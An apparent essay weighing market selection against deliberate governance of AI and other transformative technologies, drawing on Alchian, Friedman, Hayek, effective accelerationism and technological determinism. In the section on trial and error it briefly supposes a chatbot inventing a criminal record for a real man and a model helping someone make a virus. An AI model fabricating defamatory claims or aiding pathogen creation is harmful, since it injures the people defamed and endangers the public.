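# Market selection or deliberate governance: who should steer transformative technologies?

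## What is in dispute

In September 2026 the heads of three large technology companies disagreed in public about who should set the pace of artificial intelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), head of the AI developer Anthropic, asked companies and governments to deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities. A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, replied at a conference in San Francisco that "the market forces are already there" and that the industry needed no new laws (Business Today, *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, replied in a post the same day that developers have a natural incentive to build well-behaved AI agents because people will not want ones that fail to do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

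This dispute is a recent version of an older one. Some people hold that market competition works like evolution, and that societies should therefore let it steer powerful technologies. Others hold that societies can and should decide deliberately how people develop and use them. Both sides rely on a few terms that people use loosely in everyday speech.

### The terms

A transformative technology is one that can change the economy, security or way of life of whole societies. Nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and advanced AI are the usual examples. This scale matters to the dispute because people who never bought the technology and perhaps never heard of it live with its consequences.

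Market selection is the process in which profitable products, firms and technologies spread and the others shrink or vanish. It has three parts: variation, selection and retention. Bakeries in a town might vary, for example, with one baking sourdough, another selling cheap white rolls and a third opening at five in the morning. Selection happens over the next year or two, as the early opener makes money from workers on their way to the factory, while the sourdough bakery fails to cover its rent and closes. Retention follows when the early opener takes over the empty shop and keeps the same hours there, and the seller of white rolls, having seen the queue, starts to open early too. Most of the town's bread now comes from shops that open at five, although nobody decided that it should, and the first baker may have chosen that hour for reasons unrelated to profit.

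The selection environment consists of the laws, prices, customers and rivals that determine which firms and technologies succeed. In the town it includes the factory's shifts, the price of flour and any by-law on night work. If the factory closes, or the council forbids baking before six, a different bakery may survive, even if no baker has changed how he works.

A spontaneous order is a pattern that arises from many people's actions without anyone having designed it. The economist Friedrich Hayek's main example was the market. *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* (Barry, 1982) retells an older example, the Austrian economist Carl Menger's 1883 account of the origin of money. Under barter, people begin to accept goods that are easy to pass on, even when they have no use for them, because they can exchange them later. A few traders see the advantage early, the rest follow, and eventually one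 good serves as money without any contract or statute. Spontaneous order and market selection often appear together, and Barry complains that Hayek conflated them. Barry is right to keep them apart, because an account of spontaneous order explains how a pattern forms out of individual actions, while an account of selection explains why some rules or firms outlast their rivals.

Deliberate governance means conscious collective decisions, made by states or recognised bodies or through treaties, about whether and how people develop or use a technology. The decision must be collective, so a company that holds back its own product because of safety doubts is still acting within the market, however conscientious it is. In September Huang said that companies did not need "some adult" to tell them when to slow down. *The market cannot police AI on its own* (2026), from the South Korean newspaper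 Dong-Ilbo, responds that the adults should be stable political and judicial institutions rather than individual political leaders or a few executives. That is close to what deliberate governance means in this dispute.

People often confuse two senses of legitimacy. In the descriptive sense, an authority is legitimate when people accept its right to decide. In the normative sense, it is legitimate when it has that right. A dictator may be widely accepted without having any right to rule, and a properly constituted safety agency may have the right to decide even if half the country disputes it. A survey showing that people accept an authority therefore doesn't establish that it deserves their acceptance, which requires a separate argument.

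### Markets as evolution: a short history

In *Social Statics* (1851), published eight years before Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the English philosopher Herbert Spencer objected to state relief for the poor, arguing that it interfered with the process by which people adapt to social life. He coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, after reading Darwin. Unlike modern biologists, Spencer believed that parents pass on traits they acquire through effort, so he thought hardship improved people by making them exert themselves as well as by removing the weak. In the United States, the Yale sociologist William Graham Sumner described millionaires as a product of natural selection. Historians later called such writers "social Darwinists", a label that critics have used far more often than adherents.

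This early version of the analogy included the value judgement that those who come out on top are better, so helping the others does harm. Biology does not support that judgement. In biology, an organism is fit if it leaves more descendants than its rivals in a particular environment, so even a parasite such as a tapeworm can be very fit. Anyone who wants to praise the survivors of competition needs some further reason.

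The economists who revived the analogy in the middle of the twentieth century had a narrower purpose. Firms cannot use profit maximisation, which standard theory assumed, as a guide to action when the future is uncertain, because they do not know which action will bring the highest profit. "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (Alchian, 1950) proposed looking at firms' results instead of their reasoning. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended or understood. Alchian began with an extreme model in which firms have no foresight, and showed that an economist could still predict which kinds of firm would survive. He then added imitation and trial and error. In his scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

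Alchian's best-known illustration concerns travellers who leave Chicago by car, each on a road picked at random. Only one of the roads has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the cars will be a day later, though no driver planned anything, and onlookers may well credit the lucky ones with foresight. *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023), a chapter published by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours free markets, opens with this example. Alchian added that if the petrol were moved to another road, different travellers would get through, although none of them had changed route. That point matters more here than it did to him. Nobody in the story asks who put the petrol stations where they are, but somebody has usually chosen the laws, subsidies and patents that play the same role for technologies.

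Alchian's criterion was also modest. A firm needs positive profits, and to earn them it has to do better than its actual rivals, which may be a low bar. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if nobody runs hard. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, made a stronger claim for the same mechanism. He argued that even if habit or pure chance governs a firm's decisions, the firm will prosper and expand if its behaviour happens to match what a well-informed profit maximiser would do. Otherwise, it will lose resources and depend on outside money to survive. He concluded that economists may therefore treat firms as if they maximised profit. The argument was meant to defend what Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, call "extreme rationality hypotheses", including the assumption that firms fully know their technology and all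 prices.

*A Tale of Two Classics*, an essay that reads Friedman alongside the evolutionary biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, identifies the weakness in his step as what biologists call naive adaptationism, the assumption that a trait which has survived must have survived because it is useful. Traits can persist for many reasons, so a careful evolutionist treats usefulness as one hypothesis and tests it against others. The objection seems sound, and it applies to technologies as much as to firms.

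Friedman himself set a further limit on his argument about selection. His essay opens by distinguishing positive science, which concerns what is, from normative science, which concerns what ought to be, and the argument is wholly positive. Even if it succeeds completely, it shows that surviving firms behave like profit maximisers and leaves open whether what they sell does anyone any good. *The ideologies of positive economics* (Rugitsky, 2015) nevertheless connects the essay with the rise of neoliberal thinking, the movement to leave more of social life to markets.

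The economist Sidney Winter, one of Alchian's early critics, asked how market selection could retain profitable behaviour. A firm that finds such behaviour by accident and does not know what it did right can hardly repeat it, and its rivals can hardly copy it. Selection will also be weak where competition is weak. Richard Nelson and Winter answered the question about retention in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that firms run on routines, the settled ways in which they set prices, operate machines or choose research projects. Routines persist from year to year and so serve the function of genes. A firm that does badly searches for new routines, often by imitating a competitor, which makes economic evolution faster and more purposeful than biological evolution.

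Nelson and Winter also defined the selection environment broadly, to include customers, rivals, the rules and regulators' preferences that affect what is profitable, and how easily firms can learn from one another. A medicine fails in this environment if the regulator refuses to license it, just as it does if no patient will take it. On this view, law is one of the conditions under which market selection happens, so a proposal to leave a technology to the market is incomplete until it specifies which laws the market will operate under.

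### The argument in four steps

The case for leaving transformative technologies to market selection seldom appears in full. Written out, it runs as follows.

1. Markets select: technologies and firms that earn profits spread, and the others shrink or vanish.
2. This selection yields outcomes that are good for people.
3. No deliberate authority would do better.
4. Therefore societies are justified in leaving technology to the market.

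The claim that markets select is empirical, and Alchian's reasoning supports it well. How far it holds in a given industry depends on how strong competition is and where firms get their money. Dong-A Ilbo points out that technology companies depend more on outside funding as they grow. A firm funded by investors can make losses for years, and while the money lasts, its survival depends on what investors expect and only indirectly on what customers pay.

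The claim that selection yields good outcomes depends on a value judgment that can easily go unnoticed. Alchian wrote of the "success" that an economic system discovers. The economist Donald Boudreaux, in the Cafe Hayek post *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2019), takes the word to refer to arrangements that make all parties better off and also help third parties improve their own position. Many profitable arrangements fit that description, but Alchian's test was realised profit, and a factory that saves money by dumping its waste into a river also passes that test. Menger was interested in undesigned institutions but did not conclude that they produce good outcomes. Barry quotes him as saying that common law, which grew up without a designer, had often harmed the common good and that legislation had often corrected it. The investor Marc Andreessen is less cautious. His 2023 manifesto describes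 markets as an "exploratory, evolutionary, adaptive system", and *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) finds that market success becomes a form of moral legitimacy in his text.

The claim that no authority would do better than markets is comparative, which makes it more robust than it looks. A person can think poorly of what markets produce and still defend them by arguing that officials would know less or serve themselves. Hayek's point that no single authority can gather the knowledge dispersed among millions of people supports the first argument. But the strength of the claim depends heavily on what the authority is supposed to do. Planning the output of a whole industry takes far more knowledge than making firms pay for the damage they cause.

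Someone can accept all this and still reject the conclusion, which follows only if good results are enough to justify an arrangement. Many people think that those who bear a grave risk are entitled to a say in it, however well things turn out. A libertarian who believes that people have a right to build and trade as they please can also reach the conclusion without showing that selection yields good outcomes. Knowing only that somebody is "for the market" or "against" it is therefore not very informative. One also has to know which of these claims they accept, and for which technologies, since a person can consistently trust selection with bread but not with pathogens.

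Few serious defenders of markets want no law at all. Spencer wanted a state that enforced contracts and protected people from violence. In Barry's account, Hayek held that markets cannot supply police and defence, and allowed that pollution might call for collective action. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg relies on legal liability as well as market incentives. Legislators and judges create that liability. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there is a "0% chance AI will end the world by 2030"* (Business Today) reports that Huang would apply existing laws to AI, and *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told a meeting held by King Charles that lawmakers should regulate products.

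The other side also wants to keep competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits "market-like forces" with spreading good safety practice from one company to the next, and invokes Adam Smith's invisible hand. He also proposes legal speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves in that essay. He and Huang both accept some law and some competition, but they disagree about whether the law should apply only once a company has a product to sell or should already govern how fast the company may develop it.

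## The case for markets as a way of finding things out

Huang would delay new laws until a company has a product to sell. The most serious argument for waiting that long, which comes mainly from Hayek, is that nobody knows in advance what a new technology is good for, who will want it or which version will work. People find these things out by trying, so an authority that decides early has to guess. This argument supports the claim that no deliberate authority would do better than markets.

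### Dispersed knowledge and the price of tin

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a central planner could run an economy efficiently. *Hayek on Competition* (Veljanovski, 2023) recounts that they expected the planner to collect data from state enterprises and work out the prices a market would have reached. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) replied that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of calculation only if one mind had all the facts about resources, techniques and wants. Those facts exist as fragments, often contradictory ones, in the heads of separate people. Hayek's point that no single authority can gather them is known as the knowledge problem.

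The claim depends on a distinction between scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, and knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Hayek concedes that a body of well-chosen experts may command the best scientific knowledge, although somebody then has to choose the experts. His example of the second kind is a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. The shipper has to know which ship leaves which port on Thursday with room to spare, and that knowledge is worthless by Friday. He cannot usefully send it to a ministry as a statistic, because statisticians lump together things that differ in place and quality, and his living depends on those differences. Hayek concludes that the decision has to stay with "the man on the spot".

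But the man on the spot knows little about the rest of the world, and his plans have to fit with everyone else's. Hayek's solution is the price system, which he illustrates with tin. If somebody finds a new use for tin, or a mine closes, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A canning firm on another continent sees the higher price and switches some of its cans to another metal. That raises the price of the other metal, so its users economise too, and the effect spreads to its substitutes in turn. Hardly anyone involved knows why tin became scarcer, and the reason doesn't change what they should do. Hayek compares them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He calls it a "marvel" that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without being ordered to. He did not think the adjustment was ever perfect, but he thought nobody had yet designed a replacement that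 still left people free to choose their work and use what they know.

One objection is that computers have changed this. In 1967 Lange wrote that an electronic computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second. Veljanovski also quotes Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, who argued in 2012 that people increasingly leave even private choices, such as which film to watch, to centralised systems, and that dispersed information is therefore less of a problem for planners than it once was. The objection has some force if the planner's problem was that data were hard to collect. Veljanovski answers that much of what people know about their circumstances never becomes data. Hayek gives a better answer in his later work, where he argues that many of the relevant facts do not exist until people compete.

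### Competition as discovery

Nobody would hold a race, set an examination or offer a prize for a poem if they already knew who would win. Hayek (2002) applies this to the economy in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English translation of a 1968 lecture. He argues that people learn through competition which things are scarce, how valuable they are, and even which things are goods at all, whereas textbook theory takes the list of scarce goods as given. In 1978 no ministry could have looked up the demand for electronic spreadsheets, because almost nobody had used one. The program VisiCalc went on sale the next year, and accountants began to buy small computers to run it.

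Competition is therefore worth having only where its results are unpredictable, and it works partly by disappointing people whose plans turn out badly. Nobody can measure how well it did in a particular case, since that would require knowing the facts it was supposed to uncover. Hayek thought that one could only compare whole societies, and that those that used competition had clearly done better over the history of civilisation. He also insisted on comparing the market with other methods that people could actually use, rather than with an all-knowing planner. That is fair, and by the same standard defenders of markets should not compare real regulators with a market in which every price is right.

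The discovery argument also gives a reason to distrust majorities. In the same lecture Hayek warned that discovery fails if a majority can stop the few who want to experiment, because most people change their habits only after a few have shown the way and competition has forced the rest to follow. He adds in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that every new taste begins as the taste of a few. A product that needs majority approval before anyone may sell it might never get the chance to win that majority over. Hayek expressly set aside competition's role in technical progress in the 1968 lecture, but later writers turned his argument into a rule for new technologies.

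### Permissionless innovation

The best-known version of that rule is "permissionless innovation", the idea that society does best when innovators need no prior approval. It comes from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach to policy. The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* says he would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted law against specific abuses. Under a similar rule in The Living Library's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, no one may stop an invention without "a compelling case" that it will bring serious harm.

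So the rule is largely about who has to prove what. With a really new technology, neither side can prove much, so the default decides most cases. The best reason to allow by default is that a regulator's mistake is easier to see when it wrongly allows a product than when it wrongly forbids one. Victims of a harmful product complain and newspapers print their names, but nobody complains about losing a product they never knew they would have had. An official who learns only from complaints will therefore forbid too much.

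Recent writers have used this reasoning against AI legislation. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that the future needs protection from the law, reversing the usual call to "future-proof" the law. Dickinson traces a pattern from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, in which people first marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate. Citing Hayek's 1945 essay, he argues that legislatures cannot gather the local and changing information that detailed rules require, especially in a field that moves as fast as AI. As a result, he argues, they end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized".

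Dickinson would govern AI mainly through the general law that courts already apply to everyone: compensation for harm, enforcement of contracts, due process and criminal penalties. Judges build up this law case by case, usually after something has gone wrong and with the facts in front of them, so it is a kind of trial and error. He accepts that new legislation is sometimes sensible, but wants it to be rare, modest and general. His main objection is to statutes that single out one technology early.

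The other recent arguments go further. *The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence* (2025) uses Hayek's ideas to argue against the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose essay *Harms of AI* advocates broad state regulation. It borrows from Leonard Read's 1958 essay "I, Pencil", which argues that no single person knows how to make a pencil. AI likewise comes from a global production chain with many interdependent parts, and the article concludes that free markets reduce AI's risks better than central regulation does. The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because people can recognize a product's dangers without knowing how to make it. They can know, for example, that children chew pencils and that lead paint is poisonous.

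The International Center for Law & Economics, in *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, treats the American dispute over whether Washington or the states should regulate AI as a distraction, and argues that neither has the knowledge, incentives or capacity to do so effectively. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* lists reputation and feedback, along with prices, among the mechanisms that would do the job instead. Including more than prices makes the position harder to dismiss, since a company may lose its good name over a harm that no price reflects. But reputation works only if the public can find out who caused the harm.

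### What trial and error depends on

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek compares competition to scientific experiment and says that in both cases we can judge the value of the results only by the conditions of the trial. His argument implies at least four conditions for risky technologies, though he does not list them himself.

- Errors stay local, so that a failed trial hurts a few people and leaves the rest able to carry on.
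- Feedback arrives in time, before everybody has copied the mistake.
- Those who err bear the cost. Otherwise they have no reason to stop, and their rivals have no reason to do anything different.
- Another trial is possible.

The passenger lift, one of Dickinson's examples, meets all four conditions. When a lift falls, it injures people in one building. Investigators can usually find the cause within weeks, and engineers can then fit a better brake everywhere else. The owner or the maker pays, but only because courts make them, so even in this easy case the market depends on the law for one of the conditions.

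Leaded petrol is a much worse case for the argument. In the 1920s refiners began adding a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking, and drivers could tell that their cars ran better. Lead from the exhaust settled in the streets, where children breathed and swallowed it, including children whose families had no car. It harmed their mental development, but no parent could trace the harm to a particular refinery, and drivers and refiners did not pay for it. Some doctors warned of the danger in the 1920s, but the United States began to take lead out of petrol only in the 1970s. Refiners could try again and found other ways to stop the knocking, but this did not help the children who had already swallowed the lead.

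A laboratory that let an engineered, highly contagious virus escape might fail on every count. The error would spread across borders, and the feedback would be an epidemic. The damage would far exceed the laboratory's assets, so no court could make it pay in full, and the people who died would get no second attempt.

Whether trial and error suits AI depends on the particular use and how the model is released. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real man, he can find out and sue for defamation, and the developer can pay him and correct the fault. Dickinson uses defamation by language models as one of his cases to argue that general law is sufficient, and it supports his argument well. If the same model helps somebody make the virus, the conditions for trial and error fail, as they do for the laboratory. They can also fail because of how a company releases its product. A developer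 can withdraw a model that runs on its own machines, but it cannot recall the copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

Thierer's exception for concrete, near-term threats deals with part of this difficulty. It might well cover the virus, but it would probably have allowed leaded petrol, because that harm was slow and spread thinly over millions of people. It also doesn't help when the first concrete evidence of a threat would be the disaster itself, and economists have modelled how irreversible harm raises the value of waiting. Correcting a technology also becomes harder once everyone depends on it, which is half of the Collingridge dilemma. Thierer replies, in a passage Dickinson quotes, that policy should not follow "fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios". People can imagine a catastrophe for any invention, and if that were enough to stop it, very little would get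 built. This is a good reason to require evidence of harm, even if the harm is distant.

### What prices leave out, and how much a rule-maker must know

Hayek's tin example can also show how prices mislead. Suppose tin becomes cheaper because a smelter has started dumping its arsenic waste into a river. The canning firm and thousands of other buyers see the lower price and use more tin, without knowing why the price fell. The price system has worked just as Hayek describes, yet it has led everyone to use more tin when producing it has become more harmful. Not needing to know the cause was an advantage when a mine closed, but here it keeps buyers from seeing the damage.

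Hayek knew that prices can leave things out. Veljanovski quotes his reply that travellers do not throw away the map of a strange country just because it is not wholly accurate. This is a good argument against abolishing prices, but it gives no reason not to correct them. If the smelter had to pay a tax on its waste, or damages to the people downstream, its costs would include the harm and the price of tin would rise.

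A more awkward objection starts from the discovery argument itself. If the results of competition are unpredictable, nobody knows beforehand that they will be good. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) argues against Hayek that competition in innovation is ambiguous because its consequences are inherently unpredictable, even though the fast pace at which markets discover new opportunities is supposed to prove that they benefit the common good. Hayek could reply that he never held evolved results to be necessarily good, only that competition uses more knowledge than any other known method. But that reply concedes a good deal, because a method can be excellent at finding out what people will buy and poor at finding out how those purchases affect their neighbours.

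How much an authority needs to know also depends on its task. To direct petrol production, it would have to know how much each town will need next month and what each refinery can make at what cost, whereas to ban lead in petrol, it has to know that lead poisons people and how to test for it. Refiners can then compete to find a substitute, which the authority need not identify in advance. The knowledge behind such a ban is largely scientific, the kind Hayek was willing to concede to experts. His argument is therefore a strong objection to planning an industry but a much weaker one to forbidding a harm.

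The knowledge problem still has some force. A rule-maker ought to know what benefits a ban will prevent, including those from uses nobody has tried yet, and no expert has that information. Some harms are also hard to define. A laboratory can measure the lead in a litre of petrol, but a law against AI systems that deceive their users needs a definition of deception and some way to detect it. Legislators who lack both will be tempted to prescribe procedures instead, such as particular tests or documents, and every such rule relies on a guess about how the technology works and where it is going. Dickinson's warning seems right here. The knowledge problem is a good objection to detailed instructions for an immature technology, but a weak one to making companies pay for damage that others can trace to them or to forbidding an outcome that an inspector can measure.

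### What Hayek allowed the state to do

Hayek drew similar distinctions. In *The Road to Serfdom* (Hayek, 1944) he warned against confusing his opposition to central planning with "a dogmatic laissez-faire attitude". He rejected controls on prices and quantities because prices then stop reflecting changes in circumstances. He was willing to allow limits on methods of production if they applied to all producers equally and were not an indirect way to control prices and quantities. His examples include bans on certain poisonous substances, special precautions in their use and limits on working hours. For these, he wrote, the only question is whether the advantages outweigh the social costs. He also accepted that regulation must replace the price mechanism for factory smoke and some effects of deforestation, where the owner cannot be made to pay for the damage.

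Hayek kept to this view in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), where he says that the principle of liberty cannot justify confining government to maintaining law and order, and that only its coercive measures need strict limits. The third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979) says that for markets to work well, producers must be able to withhold benefits from people who will not pay, and must pay for all the harm they do. Hayek thought that privately owned movable goods largely meet these conditions, but that land, air and water often do not. He also says in that volume that restrictions on the sale of arms, explosives, poisons and drugs, and some safety rules for production, help people to choose intelligently and may sometimes be indispensable.

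He then asks whether the law should merely settle what a seller may call a product, or should forbid the sale of uncertified products. He says this is probably just a question of expediency. But he insists that everyone who meets the published standard has a legal claim to a certificate, so that officials cannot use certificates to regulate supply.

A certificate that a seller must obtain before selling is a form of permission, so Hayek allowed the state more power than permissionless innovation does, at least over dangerous goods. Writers who cite him against any AI regulation claim more than his texts support. Dickinson has better support when he cites Hayek in favour of general rules that treat everyone alike. But Hayek accepted rules about poisons, which are only one class of goods, so a statute does not violate his principles merely because it concerns AI. He would have had more reason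 to object to an agency that decides, company by company, who may train a large model. Amodei's proposed speed limits for AI systems that improve themselves are harder to classify. They resemble a restriction on methods if they bind every developer equally, and a control on quantities if they ration how much capability the industry may produce.

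## The case that technological evolution is good or cannot be steered

Hayek defended competition as the best available way of using knowledge, but he never promised that its results would be good. Two more recent arguments make stronger claims. Effective accelerationists hold that technological competition continues the process that produced life, and that people should help it along. Technological determinists hold that physics and incentives fix the course of technology, so choice hardly affects it. People often combine these two arguments, but they are hard to reconcile. Anyone who fears that regulators will ruin the future must believe that regulators can change it, which a strict determinist denies.

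### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 with a few anonymous accounts on Twitter. The name parodies effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and had come to worry about dangerous AI. *Forbes* revealed in 2023 that one of the founders, who called himself "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google, according to Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*. The founders set out their theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points that moves from physics to economic policy.

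The physics comes from Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", the idea that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and give off more of that energy. The founders infer that futures in which matter captures more energy are more likely. They argue that life copies itself and evolves because living things are good at capturing energy, and more of them capture more. Intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale, because an animal that can learn where food is doesn't have to wait for its descendants to evolve the habit of going there.

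The founders then extend the idea to firms and states, which they call "meta-organisms" because each consists of many people. Under capitalism these compete for resources, which they think typically go to those useful to civilisation. The founders therefore call capitalism "a form of intelligence".

They argue against regulation by appealing to a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, under which a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. By the same reasoning, a society that tries many things at once should adapt faster. In their view, regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system, and the reports they rely on lose detail on the way up the hierarchy. Regulators also make the system more uniform to keep it manageable, which lets a corrupt official at the top damage all of it. The founders would therefore let the free market determine what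 a new technology is good for.

Much of this argument is Hayek's knowledge problem restated in engineering terms, and it doesn't depend on the physics. The worry about mistakes at the top is reasonable, because if an agency makes every power company build the same reactor, every reactor has the same fault. But rules differ in how they affect variety. The ban on leaded petrol removed one additive and left refiners free to try others. Competition also removes variety, as it did among the town's bakeries, and a law that breaks up a monopoly can restore some. Wanting as much variation as possible is therefore a reason to oppose uniform technical standards, but hardly a reason to oppose regulation in general.

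The physics supports the conclusion even less, because no regulator can violate the laws of thermodynamics. A reader commenting on the 2026 post *the slow death of the accelerationist* observed that altruists and regulators are also part of nature, and that e/acc needs to explain why they arise. If evolution produced both entrepreneurs and regulators, appealing to evolution cannot settle which of them should prevail.

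A tendency in nature also gives us no reason to approve of it. The founders want people to follow the "will of the universe". A reader of their notes replied by describing a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer and explains at length how her body will nourish the soil. The doctor may be right about the ecology, but the woman still has a good reason to want treatment.

The founders also have an unusual idea of success. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some of them, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists. They want more intelligence, spread across the universe and using more energy, whether or not humans are part of it. They do want this intelligence to be conscious, and they tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligence, which they say would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They offer no evidence for this. If unconscious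 machines compete just as well, selection could fill the galaxy with things that feel nothing, which would be a failure by the founders' own standard.

### What became of the movement

In *The Automation Race*, Roose describes the movement's public debut, a party in a San Francisco nightclub in late 2023 where the musician Grimes played records under a banner that read "Accelerate or Die". Its adherents wanted developers to publish AI software openly so that large companies would not control it. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, among the technology figures who noticed the movement. Some of these figures added "e/acc" to their online names.

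By 2026, according to *the slow death of the accelerationist*, e/acc was "for the most part, dead". The post argues that AI had become ordinary, so believing in it no longer set anyone apart. The commenter who asked about regulators suggested that e/acc faded because it had won, since it wanted a technology industry free to build without regulation.

Xataka reports that accelerationist ideas spread from anonymous accounts through the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to the White House, where the investor David Sacks carried them. It also reports that a political committee funded by the firm and by Greg Brockman of OpenAI had raised more than 75 million dollars to oppose AI regulation. In September 2026 Basu, in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, still wrote of the president's "accelerationist AI doctrine". At the end of that month Donald Trump and the heads of several AI companies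 announced a short agreement on governing AI, which he called "tremendous self-regulation", according to The New Republic's *Trump Just Pledged to Let AI Companies Do Whatever They Want*.

It is harder to show that the philosophy caused any of this. Investors had commercial reasons to oppose regulation before they heard the thermodynamic argument. The Business Times' *Which AI camp has Trump’s ear now?* describes the administration's first-year policy as aiming to deregulate and out-innovate China, and neither aim requires believing that the universe has a will. The article adds that people with security concerns now contest the accelerationists' preference for light regulation.

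Verdon was still arguing the case in April 2026, when the investment firm a16z posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a debate between him and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin defended "d/acc", which the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarizes as accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Both men favor acceleration, so they disagreed about whether anyone can steer it. Technological determinists have a more developed answer to that question than e/acc supporters do.

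### The argument that nobody can steer technology

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argued for technological determinism in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have, "to a first approximation", already fixed the course of civilisation, and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses.

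Part of their evidence is that several people often make the same invention at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such cases were the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a technology follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train the language model GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

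Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors matter less than schoolbooks suggest. If Bell had thrown his telephone away, the world would have had Gray's, so a company that holds back alone may achieve little. But it doesn't show that a rule binding both Bell and Gray would have failed, and deliberate governance consists of such rules. If anything, simultaneous invention is a reason to prefer binding rules to voluntary restraint.

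Luke Drago disputes the inference about the order in which technologies are built. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users, so he and Mechanize have rival commercial interests in the answer. In *Technocalvinism*, he names the determinist view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. He accepts that inventions often come in clusters. But several technologies are usually within reach at the same time, and he thinks people can choose which to build first. For example, people can make bigger shields before bigger arrows, and engineers could prioritise defences against cyberattacks over new ways to attack.

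His most interesting example is AI. Google published the research behind today's language models when it could have kept it secret, and OpenAI started as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. Drago believes that choices like these brought general AI decades closer. He cannot show that it was decades, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Google hadn't published. Still, even a few years would matter to a government trying to prepare.

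Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed in isolation. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation that had been separate from his own for more than 10,000 years but had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and the number zero. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and of octopuses and their relatives, which evolved separately but share a similar camera-like design. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

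They include the wheel among the technologies developed by separate civilisations. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but built no carts. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals, but people can push a handcart, and the Aztecs already made slaves carry their goods. A determinist could answer that Mexico City is full of cars today. Drago calls this answer unfalsifiable, because it treats any missing technology as one that has yet to arrive.

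He is right about the logic, but the timescale seems a bigger problem for the determinist. Writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years after it did in Mesopotamia. If convergence allows for gaps like that, a society could delay a technology for several centuries and still fit the pattern, and most people who want to slow AI down are asking for a much shorter delay.

The argument therefore depends mostly on what Barnett and colleagues say about substitutes. They concede that societies have restrained some technologies, such as nuclear power, but say that coal, oil and gas could do the same job. In their view, the proper test is a technology that quickly gives its owners a large advantage they can't get any other way. They argue that attempts to restrain such technologies have failed, citing nuclear weapons, the printing press and strong encryption. They discount the apparent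 counterexample of human cloning because they think its advantages would take many decades to appear, so one generation of abstaining from it proves little.

Drago objects that this narrows the thesis from technologies in general to those that give a decisive advantage. He also thinks the narrower thesis is unfalsifiable, because any technology people renounce can be reclassified as not decisive. That danger is real, but Barnett and colleagues can avoid it by naming the decisive technologies in advance. They do name AI, and predict that any nation that refuses it will fall far behind. This is a respectable prediction because it could prove false, but AI is not yet evidence for the thesis.

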